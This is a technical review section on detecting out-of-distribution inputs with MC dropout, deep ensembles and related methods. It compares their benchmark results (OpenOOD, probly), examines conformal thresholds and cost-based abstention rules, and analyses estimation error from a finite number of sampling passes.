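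The same happens with any fixed linear relation among the inputs. If every training image satisfies Σ_j c_j x_j = c₀, the corresponding combination of first-layer weights and bias keeps its prior distribution. Izmailov and colleagues tested this by adding noise to digits along the 50 directions in which the training images varied least. The noise badly reduced the HMC network's accuracy but barely affected the conventional network's. The two networks were about equally robust to noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation.

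In a linear regression, the random contributions cancel in the average, so the average output under the posterior equals the output at the most probable weights and only the spread grows. They don't fully cancel after a ReLU, because it replaces negative values with zero. Suppose a unit receives a total of 1 from the ordinary pixels of one digit and −1 from those of another, so that it outputs 1 and 0. If an edge pixel now has intensity 3 and its weight has a prior variance of 1, the average outputs become 1.76 and 0.76, so the unit is now active on average for the second digit when it should output 0. Many such changes in the first layer can make later layers choose the wrong class.

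In this situation the second premise is true, but the rule can still discard answers that a conventional network would have got right. Posterior samples disagree because the image contains something absent from training, even though the digit may still be legible. A lit edge pixel is also unrelated to whether the image shows a digit, so the disagreement does not distinguish a noisy 7 from a letter with the same noise.

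Deep ensembles and MC dropout largely avoid the loss of accuracy under noise because they stay close to conventional training, which drives the unconstrained weights towards zero. In the earlier two-input example, the same behavior left dropout with no variance at (0, 1), and therefore no warning signal there.

Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior that deliberately keeps first-layer weights small in directions where the training inputs don't vary. If the inputs are centered on zero and have covariance matrix Σ, these weights have prior covariance αΣ + εI, where ε is small. The prior variance in a direction that never varies in training is only ε, so changes in that direction barely affect the output of any sampled network. This prior made the HMC network competitive with deep ensembles on corrupted images and on related datasets. But it should also weaken the score for OOD inputs whose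 only unusual feature lies in such a direction, because the samples can hardly disagree about it.

Izmailov and colleagues argue that accuracy under shift and OOD detection need not conflict, and point out that deep ensembles outperform single networks at both. This shows that one method can improve both, but not that one prior can maximize both. They add that a good measure of uncertainty should not be near its maximum for an image that is slightly corrupted but still recognizable.

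Small training sets leave more directions unconstrained, so the harm should be greatest on small sets, where Raina and Schmah found the largest benefit. With 50 training digits, Izmailov and colleagues' HMC network classified 53.4 percent of test images correctly and their conventional network 66.4 percent. With 1,000 digits, both classified about 90 percent correctly. Raina and Schmah found the reverse with 500 digits, 92.6 percent for the Bayesian network and 84.2 percent for the ordinary one. But they tuned the prior of a mean-field approximation and trained the ordinary network without a prior, whereas Izmailov and colleagues' conventional network kept the weight decay that a Gaussian prior implies. Part of the apparent benefit of Bayesian averaging on small datasets may therefore come from regularization, which does not require disagreement between samples.

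## How well weight-sampling scores detect unfamiliar inputs on benchmarks

The arguments about priors show that weight samples can agree on unfamiliar inputs, but not how often they do on real images. In benchmarks that measure this, researchers train a classifier on one dataset, score test images from that dataset and images from other datasets, and report the AUROC, which measures how well the scores separate the two groups. They can then compare dropout with other forms of weight sampling and with detectors that have no Bayesian justification.

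### Near-OOD and far-OOD test sets

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) sets out a version of this test that later work has adopted. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the near-OOD images come from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which also contain small pictures of objects, such as bottles and apples. The far-OOD images show handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes.

The near-OOD sets for ImageNet are SSB-hard, which has 49,000 images from 980 categories outside the 1,000 training classes, and NINCO, which has 5,879 images that its makers checked by hand. The far-OOD sets include Textures and iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs. Zhang and colleagues grouped the sets by how well existing detectors did on them, because ImageNet's classes were too varied for them to define nearness by meaning. Lower scores on near-OOD images than on far-OOD images are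 therefore partly a result of this grouping, and are weak evidence that resemblance to the training classes makes detection harder.

Test sets can mislead if they contain familiar objects. Suppose a share c of the supposed OOD images actually belongs to the training classes and scores like other familiar images. A detector with a true AUROC of A then has a measured AUROC of

(1 − c) A + c/2,

because a familiar image outranks another familiar image half the time. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *OpenOOD*, the first version of the benchmark, removed 1,207 Tiny ImageNet pictures that belonged to CIFAR-10 classes and 2,502 that overlapped with CIFAR-100 classes. The Tiny ImageNet test set has 10,000 pictures, so without this cleaning a perfect detector would have scored only about 0.94 for CIFAR-10 and 0.87 for CIFAR-100. Contamination also shrinks the differences between detectors by the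 factor 1 − c.

Zhang and colleagues excluded two older test sets, LSUN-R and TIN-R, because their images contain obvious artifacts that make detection trivial. A detector can score well on such images by detecting the artifacts, even if it cannot detect unfamiliar content.

A third problem is tuning. Many detectors have adjustable settings, and in several earlier papers, including those that introduced ODIN and the Mahalanobis method, these were chosen using the OOD test images. Zhang and colleagues instead use separate validation images whose classes do not occur in the OOD test sets. Under their protocol, ODIN has a far-OOD AUROC of 0.880 and the Mahalanobis method 0.897, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data. Both scored above 0.96 on house numbers in the comparison with HMC. The test sets differ, but tuning may explain part of the two methods' large lead over HMC.

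### Dropout and a plain network in the *probly* benchmark

In November 2026, Hofman and colleagues used their *probly* package to compare 23 methods. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned the larger ResNet-50 on ImageNet, running each experiment with three random seeds. MC dropout used a dropout rate of 0.5 and 100 stochastic passes per image, the mean-field Bayesian network used 100 weight samples, and the deep ensemble had ten networks. They used mutual information as the OOD score for these three methods.

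They also tested selective prediction, which involves only familiar images. They rejected a growing share of the test images, starting with those with the highest total uncertainty, and averaged the accuracy on the remaining images over all rejection rates. If a score were unrelated to errors, this average would equal the classifier's ordinary accuracy. The average therefore depends on both the classifier's accuracy and how well the score ranks errors above correct predictions.

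| Method | ImageNet, selective prediction | ImageNet, near-OOD AUROC | ImageNet, far-OOD AUROC | CIFAR-10, selective prediction | CIFAR-10, near-OOD AUROC | CIFAR-10, far-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.927 | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.993 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
| Plain network, temperature scaling | 0.914 | 0.788 | 0.803 | 0.994 | 0.874 | 0.919 |
| MC dropout | 0.921 | 0.773 | 0.780 | 0.990 | 0.838 | 0.894 |
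| Mean-field Bayesian network | 0.930 | 0.748 | 0.778 | 0.982 | 0.828 | 0.835 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.916 | 0.785 | 0.821 | 0.993 | 0.868 | 0.901 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.935 | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.997 | 0.901 | 0.928 |
| Same ensemble, credal score | 0.930 | 0.800 | 0.828 | 0.997 | 0.918 | 0.952 |

Disagreement between dropout passes helps detect unfamiliar inputs, since every AUROC in its row is far above 0.5. But it works no better than the output of a single ordinary network, which needs one pass instead of 100. On ImageNet, the differences between dropout and the plain network were about as large as the variation between runs. On CIFAR-10, dropout was clearly worse on near-OOD images, by 0.034, and neither method's standard deviation exceeded 0.002. The far-OOD difference is less certain because the plain network's score had a standard deviation of 0.014. Dropout was also slightly worse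 at selective prediction on both datasets.

The mean-field network did better than the plain one at selective prediction on ImageNet but had the lowest near-OOD score in the table. Its prior was centered on the weights of a pretrained network, and its initial standard deviation was only 0.001, so its weight samples may have stayed too similar to produce very different predictions. Raina and Schmah also found weak mutual information with a prior based on pretrained weights.

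The deep ensemble beat the plain network in all six columns, and the only other method to do so used the same ten networks with a different score. The Laplace approximation matched the ensemble at OOD detection on ImageNet but was no better than the plain network on CIFAR-10.

Temperature scaling provides a check on these gains because it involves no weight sampling. It divides all of a trained network's logits by one constant T, fitted on held-out familiar data. On ImageNet, it achieved more than half of the ensemble's far-OOD improvement over the plain network and slightly exceeded the ensemble on near-OOD images. With more than two classes, T can change the ranking of inputs by top probability. For example, logits of (2, 0, 0) give a top probability of 0.79, and logits of (1.2, 0, −10) give 0.77. With T = 2, the top probabilities are 0.58 and 0.64, which reverses their order. Part of the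 apparent benefit of sampling may therefore come from making probabilities less extreme.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

Hofman and colleagues tested dropout only at a rate of 0.5, far above the rates that Osawa and colleagues chose for the same datasets. A lower rate might well make the network more accurate, but its effect on OOD detection is harder to predict. Changing the rate in a single linear unit with fixed weights scales every variance equally and leaves the ranking unchanged, but in a deep network it also changes the features the network learns and how noise passes from one layer to the next. The results are therefore evidence against dropout at a rate of 0.5, and a tuned version could do better.

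The ImageNet models are also an imperfect test of the theory, because Gal and Ghahramani's derivation concerns networks trained with dropout and these models all started from the same pretrained weights. They received only 20 further passes through the training data, which may have left many of the original features in place. But the CIFAR-10 networks trained from scratch for 200 passes, and there dropout did worse relative to the plain network, so pretraining cannot explain the whole result.

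Pretraining may have hurt the ensemble more. Its ten ImageNet members started from the same weights and differed only through randomness in training, such as the order of the images, while its CIFAR-10 members also started from different weights. The ensemble's near-OOD advantage over the plain network was 0.029 on CIFAR-10 and 0.006 on ImageNet, which fits this explanation, though its far-OOD advantage was larger on ImageNet.

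A more basic problem is that the methods did not all use the same score. Hofman and colleagues do not state which one they used for the plain network. It cannot have been mutual information, which is always zero for a single prediction, so it was probably the entropy or the top probability of the softmax output. They are therefore comparing the disagreement between dropout passes with the total uncertainty of a plain network. The averaged dropout prediction might do better than the disagreement, as the averaged prediction did in Raina and Schmah's CIFAR-10 experiment. That result would help a user who wants a working detector, but it would not support the claim that disagreement is the useful signal.

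The last row of the table applies a different score, the credal score, to the same ten networks as the deep ensemble. For each class, it takes the lowest and highest probabilities that any member gives. The score is the difference between the highest and lowest entropy of all probability distributions within those limits. Suppose nine members output (0.99, 0.01) and one outputs (0.5, 0.5). The mutual information is only 0.15 bits because the nine outweigh the one, but the credal score is 0.92 bits. Changing the score raised the ensemble's AUROC by 0.008 to 0.024, which is comparable to several of the differences between methods.

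### Measures of disagreement

The choice of measure matters even among scores that respond only to disagreement. In a paper from December 2025, Hofman and colleagues derived three such measures from three ways of penalizing a wrong prediction. The logarithmic loss leads to mutual information. The Brier loss, which is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the true label, leads to the sum of the predictive variances over all classes. The zero-one loss, which counts only whether the predicted label is right, leads to

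(1/T) Σ_t [max_k p_t(k) − p_t(k*)],

where T is again the number of passes and k* is the most likely class in the averaged prediction. This third measure is zero whenever all passes favor the same class, even if one pass puts its probability at 0.6 and another at 0.99.

They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and used CIFAR-100, scenes and house numbers as OOD images. Mutual information had the highest AUROC for dropout, the ensemble and the Laplace approximation on all three sets. With CIFAR-100, dropout scored 0.829 with mutual information, 0.822 with summed variance and 0.702 with the zero-one measure. The 2026 benchmark repeated the comparison with more methods and with ImageNet:

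| Method | Familiar data | OOD data | Mutual information | Summed variance | Zero-one measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC dropout | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.838 | 0.816 | 0.608 |
| Deep ensemble | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.901 | 0.893 | 0.799 |
| MC dropout | ImageNet | NINCO | 0.840 | 0.759 | 0.753 |
| Deep ensemble | ImageNet | NINCO | 0.849 | 0.787 | 0.780 |

The zero-one measure does badly because the passes usually agree on the label, even for unfamiliar images. Handwritten digits were an exception. On these, dropout had an AUROC of 0.932 with the zero-one measure, close to its 0.945 with mutual information, so the passes must have disagreed on the label for many of the digits. Digits were also the only one of the five OOD sets on which dropout beat the ensemble, though only by 0.006.

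Summed variance is nearly as good as mutual information on CIFAR-10 but falls behind on ImageNet, probably because ImageNet has more classes. If two passes are certain of different classes, the mutual information is 1 bit and the summed variance is 0.5. If the first pass instead spreads its probability evenly over 100 classes and the second over 100 different classes, the passes still disagree completely and the mutual information is still 1 bit, but the summed variance falls to 0.005. With 1,000 classes, unfamiliar images can easily produce such diffuse predictions, and summed variance then understates the disagreement because it squares the small differences in each class's probability.

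The 2025 paper cautions that the advantage of mutual information may depend on the kind of shift and on how researchers construct the test, and cites Li and colleagues' criticism of OOD benchmarks. For mutual information with dropout in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers, the first paper reports an AUROC of 0.835 and the second reports 0.898. This gap of 0.063 is larger than any difference between dropout and the plain network in the 2026 benchmark, so comparing one paper's dropout score with another paper's baseline is of little use for judging whether dropout helps.

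### Experiments in which dropout did better

Dropout beats a plain network in some studies. In Yang and colleagues' benchmark, dropout had an AUROC of 0.873 on near-OOD images for CIFAR-10, against 0.869 for the top softmax probability of a plain network, and 0.904 against 0.896 on far-OOD images. On CIFAR-100, both methods scored 0.801 on near-OOD images, and dropout scored higher on far-OOD images, with 0.794 against 0.776. But on handwritten digits, dropout scored lower on far-OOD images, with 0.971 against 0.985.

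Most of these differences are small, and Yang and colleagues ran each method only once, so they could not measure the variation between runs. Temperature scaling equaled or beat dropout in all six of these comparisons without any extra passes. The deep ensemble beat dropout in all six, scoring 0.906 and 0.932 on CIFAR-10.

Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, also found a small advantage for dropout. The familiar images again came from CIFAR-10, and the OOD images were house numbers, 50 classes from CIFAR-100 and random noise. Ray placed a single dropout layer with a rate of 0.5 before the final layer of a ResNet-18, ran 20 passes and used mutual information as the score. The average AUROC over the three OOD sets was 0.873 for dropout and 0.867 for the plain network.

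However, Ray's plain network classified only 87.1 percent of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 93.0 percent for the dropout network. Zhang and colleagues' plain ResNet-18 reached 95.1 percent on the same dataset. Ray's plain network therefore seems to have trained poorly, perhaps because early stopping ended its training too soon. Its weaker features could easily account for a difference of 0.006 in AUROC. Ray also used one random seed for both networks. On the noise images, which should be the easiest for an abstention rule, dropout did slightly worse than the plain network.

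Unlike *probly*, Ray's network used dropout in only one layer, which disturbs the learned features less. This may have helped, but no experiment here varies only the position of the dropout.

### Distances between features

Some detectors measure unfamiliarity directly instead of inferring it from disagreement. They take the vector of features z that a trained network computes just before its final layer and compare it with the features of the training images. The k-nearest-neighbor (kNN) score is the distance from z to the k-th closest training image. The Mahalanobis score is

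min_c (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c),

where μ_c is the average feature vector of class c and Σ is the covariance of the features around their class averages. It counts a deviation as large if the training images rarely vary in that direction. Both scores need only one pass, and both depend explicitly on where the training data lie, unlike the dropout variance of a linear unit.

In Ray's comparison, kNN averaged an AUROC of 0.897, ahead of a five-network ensemble at 0.883 and dropout at 0.873. Its lead over dropout comes from the noise images, on which kNN scored 0.991 and dropout 0.905. On the two sets of real photographs, dropout averaged 0.857 and kNN 0.850. The kNN detector was also limited to the features of the plain network, which was poorly trained. The standard Mahalanobis score averaged only 0.679.

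Ray's own method reached 0.948. It combines a Mahalanobis distance on rescaled features from two layers with two other scores, but it trains the combination on house numbers and noise, two kinds of image that also appear in the test. A version trained without house numbers still scored 0.922 on them, compared with 0.875 for dropout. Distances can therefore work well if the features suit them, although this method was also trained on noise.

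Zhang and colleagues ran a broader comparison of detectors that work on an already trained network. The table gives some of their results, including those for ASH, the best of these detectors on ImageNet.

| Score | CIFAR-10, near-OOD | CIFAR-10, far-OOD | ImageNet, near-OOD | ImageNet, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top softmax probability | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| kNN | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
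| Mahalanobis distance | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| ASH | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.957 |

The kNN score beats softmax confidence everywhere except on near-OOD images for ImageNet. The *probly* benchmark shows the same pattern for deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU), which fits a Gaussian density to the features of each class. On CIFAR-10, DDU beat the plain network on both kinds of OOD image, scoring 0.899 and 0.935. On ImageNet, it beat the plain network on far-OOD images (0.798) but scored far below it on near-OOD images (0.681). A likely reason is that ImageNet's 1,000 varied classes cover much of the feature space, so an image of a new but similar class often lies close to some training image.

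ASH has the highest ImageNet scores in the table but does worse than softmax confidence on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no method is best on every benchmark. Near-OOD detection on ImageNet is hard for all the methods, and even ASH rates an unfamiliar image as more familiar than a familiar one in more than a fifth of comparisons.

### Separately trained networks and masks of one network

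Deep ensembles perform better than dropout in all of these experiments, although both methods use disagreement between predictions. *Deep Ensembles* (2019) attributes the difference to the variety of functions that each method samples. Networks trained from different random starts reach solutions that give different patterns of answers. Dropout masks can move the weights far from their trained values, but the resulting networks still give similar answers.

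Suppose, for example, that a network takes two numbers as input and a positive output means class A. All training examples of class A are at (1, 1) and all those of class B are at (−1, −1), so either number is enough to tell the classes apart. One network learns the weights (2, 0) and another learns (0, 2). They agree on all the training data, but at the unfamiliar input (1, −1) the first outputs 2 and the second −2. The variance of their outputs is 0 at (1, 1) and 4 at (1, −1).

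If we instead apply dropout to the first network alone, with a keep probability of 0.9, its output is either 2 or 0 at both inputs. The variance is 0.36 at both, so it does not distinguish the unfamiliar input from the familiar one. No mask can make the network use the second input, because training never gave that input any weight.

Separate training helps only if different initial weights lead to different solutions. A linear model trained with weight decay would reach equal weights on the two inputs from any start, so every model in an ensemble would make the same predictions. Deep networks have many good solutions, but their final layer behaves like the linear model once the earlier layers are fixed.

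The *probly* benchmark tests this with a subensemble, which trains ten separate final layers on the features of one network. On CIFAR-10, its mutual information had an AUROC of 0.502 on near-OOD images and 0.498 on far-OOD images, no better than guessing, even though its selective prediction was as good as the plain network's. A batch ensemble, whose members share one set of weights but rescale them differently in each layer, scored 0.875 and 0.905, about the same as the plain network. The full ensemble scored 0.901 and 0.928. In these experiments, disagreement was useful when the members could learn different features.

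More disagreement is not always better, because random networks would disagree on everything, including familiar images. A higher dropout rate can likewise make answers more varied but less accurate. *Deep Ensembles* compares methods on both variety and accuracy and finds that the variational Bayesian methods of the time had a worse trade-off between the two than separately trained networks.

The ensemble's better trade-off requires more training. On ImageNet, Hofman and colleagues needed about 25 hours of processor time to train an ensemble-based model and 3 hours to train a single one. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble took 5 hours and the single model took 30 minutes. Once trained, the ensemble needed less computation per image than MC dropout, because it ran ten passes and MC dropout ran 100.

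## Turning a score into a calibrated abstention rule

An AUROC summarizes a score over all possible thresholds, but a deployed system needs a single threshold. The third premise is that a threshold on the disagreement between passes can achieve a specified false-alarm rate and still catch enough OOD inputs to make abstention worthwhile.

### A threshold from familiar data

A user can set the threshold by sorting the scores of familiar inputs held out for calibration. With 999 such inputs and a target false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the user abstains on any new input that scores above the 950th smallest calibration score. If the new input is also familiar, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only in the top 50 places, so the probability of a false alarm is 50/1,000, or 5 percent. For n calibration scores and a target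 rate α, the threshold is the score at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.

This is a simple case of conformal prediction, a family of methods that use held-out data to give a guaranteed error rate. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, express the rule as a p-value. When high scores indicate outliers, it is

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the score of x) / (n + 1)

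The user abstains when p(x) is at most α, and for a familiar input the probability of this is at most α.

The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration inputs and the new input would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one source meet this condition. If the calibration inputs are consecutive frames from a school camera on one quiet afternoon, a frame from next month violates it, because the calibration frames resemble each other far more than they resemble the new one. *Learning to Adapt Control Barrier Functions Under Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on robot control, avoids the dependence between successive moments by treating each whole trajectory as one calibration example, scored by its highest uncertainty.

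The 5 percent is also an average over possible calibration sets. A user who draws 999 unusually easy inputs will set the threshold too low and get too many false alarms for as long as it stays in place. For continuous scores, the actual false-alarm rate follows a beta distribution. For 95 percent of calibration sets, the rate lies between about 3.7 and 6.4 percent with 999 inputs, and between about 1.7 and 10 percent with 99. Bates and colleagues therefore propose stricter p-values that are valid for a chosen share of calibration sets. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) uses the beta distribution to find a threshold that keeps the rate below a limit with a stated probability. To be 90 percent sure of a rate of at most 5 percent, a user with 999 inputs would abstain on any new input that scores above the 959th smallest calibration score, which lowers the average rate to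 4.1 percent.

### Misses and false flags

The guarantee holds for any score, even the random numbers from the first section or a good score with its sign reversed, which ranks OOD inputs as the most familiar. In the earlier two-input example, dropout has no variance at the unfamiliar input (0, 1), so a threshold on the variance could satisfy the guarantee on familiar inputs and never flag the unfamiliar one. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) stresses that the choice of score determines how effectively the method flags outliers.

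In the benchmark by Hofman and colleagues, dropout had an AUROC of 0.78 on far-OOD images for ImageNet. An AUROC does not determine the miss rate at a given threshold, so this example assumes that the familiar and OOD scores are both Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 1 and means that differ by d. The AUROC is then Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian, and 0.78 corresponds to d = 1.09. A false-alarm rate of 5 percent puts the threshold 1.645 above the familiar mean and therefore 0.55 above the OOD mean. About 29 percent of OOD inputs score above this threshold, and the rule misses the rest.

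Among 10,000 inputs of which 1 percent are OOD, the rule flags about 29 of the 100 OOD inputs and 495 of the 9,900 familiar ones. Only about 5.5 percent of its flags are right. Among the inputs that the system still answers, the OOD share falls from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. A stricter threshold makes each flag more trustworthy but misses more OOD inputs:

| False-alarm rate | OOD inputs flagged, of 100 | Familiar inputs flagged, of 9,900 | Share of flags that are right |
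|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60 | 1,980 | 2.9% |
| 5% | 29 | 495 | 5.5% |
| 1% | 11 | 99 | 9.9% |
| 0.1% | 2 | 10 | 19% |

A much better score, with an AUROC of 0.95 and the same Gaussian shape, would let the rule catch 75 of the 100 OOD inputs at a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, but about 87 percent of its flags would still be false.

Real scores need not be Gaussian, and mutual information cannot be negative. The shape of the score distributions strongly affects how many OOD inputs the rule catches. With the AUROC held at 0.78, the rule catches 52 percent of OOD inputs if their scores have twice the standard deviation of the familiar ones, and 6 percent if they have half. To know the miss rate, a user has to measure it on OOD inputs, and the result applies only to inputs of that kind.

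*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) sets a threshold on epistemic uncertainty using only familiar robot trajectories, and notes that the guarantee covers only familiar data. It also argues that a transition above the threshold can be reliably classified as OOD, because familiar transitions rarely score so high. This follows only if OOD inputs are fairly common. In the worked example, only 5 percent of familiar inputs exceed the threshold, but they make up almost 95 percent of the flagged inputs.

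A user who handles inputs in batches can limit the share of flags that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure chooses the p-value cutoff so that the number of familiar inputs expected below it is at most a chosen share of all the inputs flagged. Bates and colleagues prove that, with conformal p-values, this limit holds on average over calibration sets. With a weak score, the procedure may flag nothing. The smallest possible p-value with 999 calibration inputs is 0.001, and about 10 of 10,000 familiar inputs would reach it by chance. To keep false flags to 10 percent, at least 100 inputs would have to score above every calibration input, but only about 12 do in the Gaussian example.

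### Unfamiliar inputs and probable errors

A system can also abstain because its answer is probably wrong, whether or not the input is familiar. Chow's rule, from 1970, sets the threshold for this using the penalties for an error and for abstaining. If the penalty is 1 for an error and 0.2 for abstaining, the system should abstain whenever the top class probability is below 0.8. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, the decision depends only on which side of the threshold the probability falls, so 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision.

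Chow's rule uses total uncertainty, because the reason for a probable error makes no difference to its cost. Hofman and colleagues prove that a system minimizes its average loss over all rejection rates by rejecting inputs in order of expected loss. When the loss counts errors, the matching score is one minus the top averaged probability, the same quantity as in Chow's rule. A rule for novelty needs a different quantity, the density ratio

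g(x) = p_out(x) / p_in(x),

which measures how much more common the input x is among OOD inputs than among familiar ones.

A confidence rule and a novelty rule can give opposite decisions. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, analyze the case in which one class is missing from the training data. For example, a classifier trained only on cats and dogs might also encounter foxes. One blurred picture is equally likely to be a cat or a dog and cannot be a fox. Another has a 90 percent chance of being a fox, 9 percent of being a cat and 1 percent of being a dog. Training without foxes rescales the cat and dog probabilities to sum to 1, so even an ideal classifier gives cat a probability of 0.5 for the first picture and 0.9 for the second. A confidence rule therefore abstains on the first picture and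 answers the second, while a novelty rule does the reverse. Mutual information may not help, because with enough training data all posterior samples would agree on 0.9.

Srivastava and Kassetty (2026) found a similar tension empirically in *Abstention Spends Its Budget on Local Label Variance More Than on Novelty*. They used decision trees to predict how readily molecules dissolve in fat, and tested the trees on molecules whose core structures were absent from training. Their abstention score, the width of the predicted interval, had a rank correlation of 0.31 with label variance among similar training molecules and 0.18 with novelty. After they controlled for label variance, the correlation with novelty fell to 0.07.

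On a second task, predicting whether a molecule crosses the blood-brain barrier, the score was in effect the variance among three models trained on resampled data. This is closer to weight sampling, though three tree models are a small ensemble. The score had a correlation of 0.53 with label variance and 0.16 with novelty, which fell to 0.05 after the same adjustment. The two factors can't be fully separated, because novel molecules also tend to have neighbors with more varied labels. Still, the score mostly identified regions where the training labels were mixed. On the first task this was a weakness, because errors correlated more with novelty (0.22) than with label variance (0.16).

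### A rule based on costs

A single rule can cover both reasons for abstaining. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, derive it from the costs of each outcome. Let an error on a familiar input cost 1, and let r(x) be the probability of such an error. Abstaining costs a on a familiar input and c on an OOD input, and answering an OOD input costs b. If a share π of all inputs is OOD, familiar and OOD cases of the same x occur in the proportion (1 − π)p_in(x) to πp_out(x). Weighting the costs by these amounts shows that abstaining is cheaper when

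r(x) + (b − c) · π/(1 − π) · g(x) > a.

Without OOD inputs, π is zero and Chow's rule remains.

The threshold for abstaining depends heavily on the cost of answering an OOD input. Suppose abstaining costs 0.2, 1 percent of inputs are OOD, and the classifier errs on 2 percent of familiar inputs. If answering an OOD input costs 1, the system should abstain only when g(x) is above about 22. If it costs 10, as it might when a false gun alert brings armed police, the threshold falls to 1.8. Covariate shift raises the threshold because the answer may still be right. If the classifier is right on 70 percent of the altered inputs, b is 0.3 and g(x) has to exceed about 180.

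The same costs determine whether the rule in the 10,000-input example is worth using. Each of the 29 correct flags saves b − 0.2, and each of the 495 false alarms costs 0.2 minus the cost of any error it prevents. With b = 1, the correct flags save 23 units and the false alarms cost up to 99, so the rule lowers the total cost only if the classifier would have been wrong on more than 15 percent of the familiar inputs the rule flags. With b = 10, the correct flags save 284 units, so the rule lowers the total cost even if the false alarms prevent no errors.

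In practice, nobody knows g(x) or π exactly. Franc and colleagues show that the best rule still adds a multiple of g(x) to r(x) if the user sets limits on the error rates instead of costs. They recommend combining two scores, one for errors and one for novelty. In a test on synthetic data, the system had to accept at least 70 percent of familiar inputs and at most 20 percent of OOD inputs. The error rate on accepted familiar inputs was 13.3 percent with the combined score and 15.7 percent with a novelty score alone. An error score alone could not meet the limits. The combined score and the novelty score had the same AUROC, 0.88, so comparing AUROCs would not have revealed the difference in error rate.

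With weight sampling, the top averaged probability can serve as the score for errors and mutual information as the score for novelty. But mutual information is not a density ratio, so the user has to choose its weight in the sum and cannot find the best weight from familiar data alone.

### Error from a finite number of passes

A score from weight sampling is an estimate and changes when the network runs again. If the probability of a class has a standard deviation of s across independent passes, the average over T passes has a standard error of s/√T, so halving the error takes four times as many passes. If half the passes give 0.9 and half give 0.1, s is 0.4, and the standard error is 0.09 with 20 passes and 0.04 with 100.

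Mutual information estimated from few passes is also too low on average, as *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* shows (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026). A small set of passes lies closer to its own average than to the average over infinitely many passes, so the measured disagreement is too small. The expected shortfall equals the expected KL divergence between these two averages, and its largest part normally shrinks in proportion to 1/T.

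The trick coin from the first section shows the size of the error. Each pass gives (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability, so the true mutual information is 1 bit.

| Passes | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 30 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average measured mutual information, in bits | 0 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Rare disagreement is harder to measure. If one pass in 20 confidently favors a different class, the true mutual information is 0.29 bits, but ten passes will all agree 60 percent of the time and score zero. With 100 passes, this happens less than 1 percent of the time. The estimate also cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of classes or the number of passes, whichever is smaller. With 1,000 classes and ten passes, the limit is 3.3 bits, although the true value could be almost 10.

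Christensen and colleagues reduce the bias with the jackknife, which recomputes the score with each pass left out in turn:

corrected score = T × (score from all passes) − (T − 1) × (average score with one pass left out)

This cancels the part of the error proportional to 1/T and needs no extra passes. For four passes of the trick coin, the average score rises from 0.78 to 1.06 bits. But individual scores can exceed 1 bit, the maximum for two classes. An even split, for example, gives a corrected score of 1.25 bits.

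An abstention threshold should be calibrated with the same number of passes that the system will run in use. If the threshold is set with 100 passes but the system runs only ten to save computing time, the estimated mutual information will be lower on average for every input whose predictions vary between passes. The system will then normally raise fewer false alarms than the threshold was set to allow, and miss more OOD inputs. Calibrating with ten passes and running 100 tends to produce more false alarms and fewer misses. In both cases, the new scores are not exchangeable with the calibration scores.

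If calibration and deployment use the same number of passes, the false-alarm guarantee holds even with two passes, because conformal calibration remains valid when scores are noisy. However, the noise increases the miss rate. In the Gaussian example, noise with the same variance as the scores across inputs would lower the AUROC from 0.78 to 0.71 and the share of OOD inputs caught from 29 to 19 percent.

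Several studies suggest that 20 to 30 passes are often enough. Mosquera Rojas, van der Voort and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis*, tried 10 to 100 passes on brain scans and found that the average uncertainty leveled off at about 20 to 30. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) used 200 passes and reports no significant change with 50 or 500. But the system decides whether to abstain from each input's score, which can still vary between runs when the average over a dataset is stable.

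The number of passes also affects the probabilities. In *Conditional Uncertainty-Aware Political Deepfake Detection with Stochastic Convolutional Neural Networks* (2026), the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.090 with one dropout pass to 0.139 with the average of 20. Accuracy on the 600 test images fell from 95.3 to 92.7 percent, although the averaged probabilities ranked real and fake images slightly better.

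### Recalibration in recent studies

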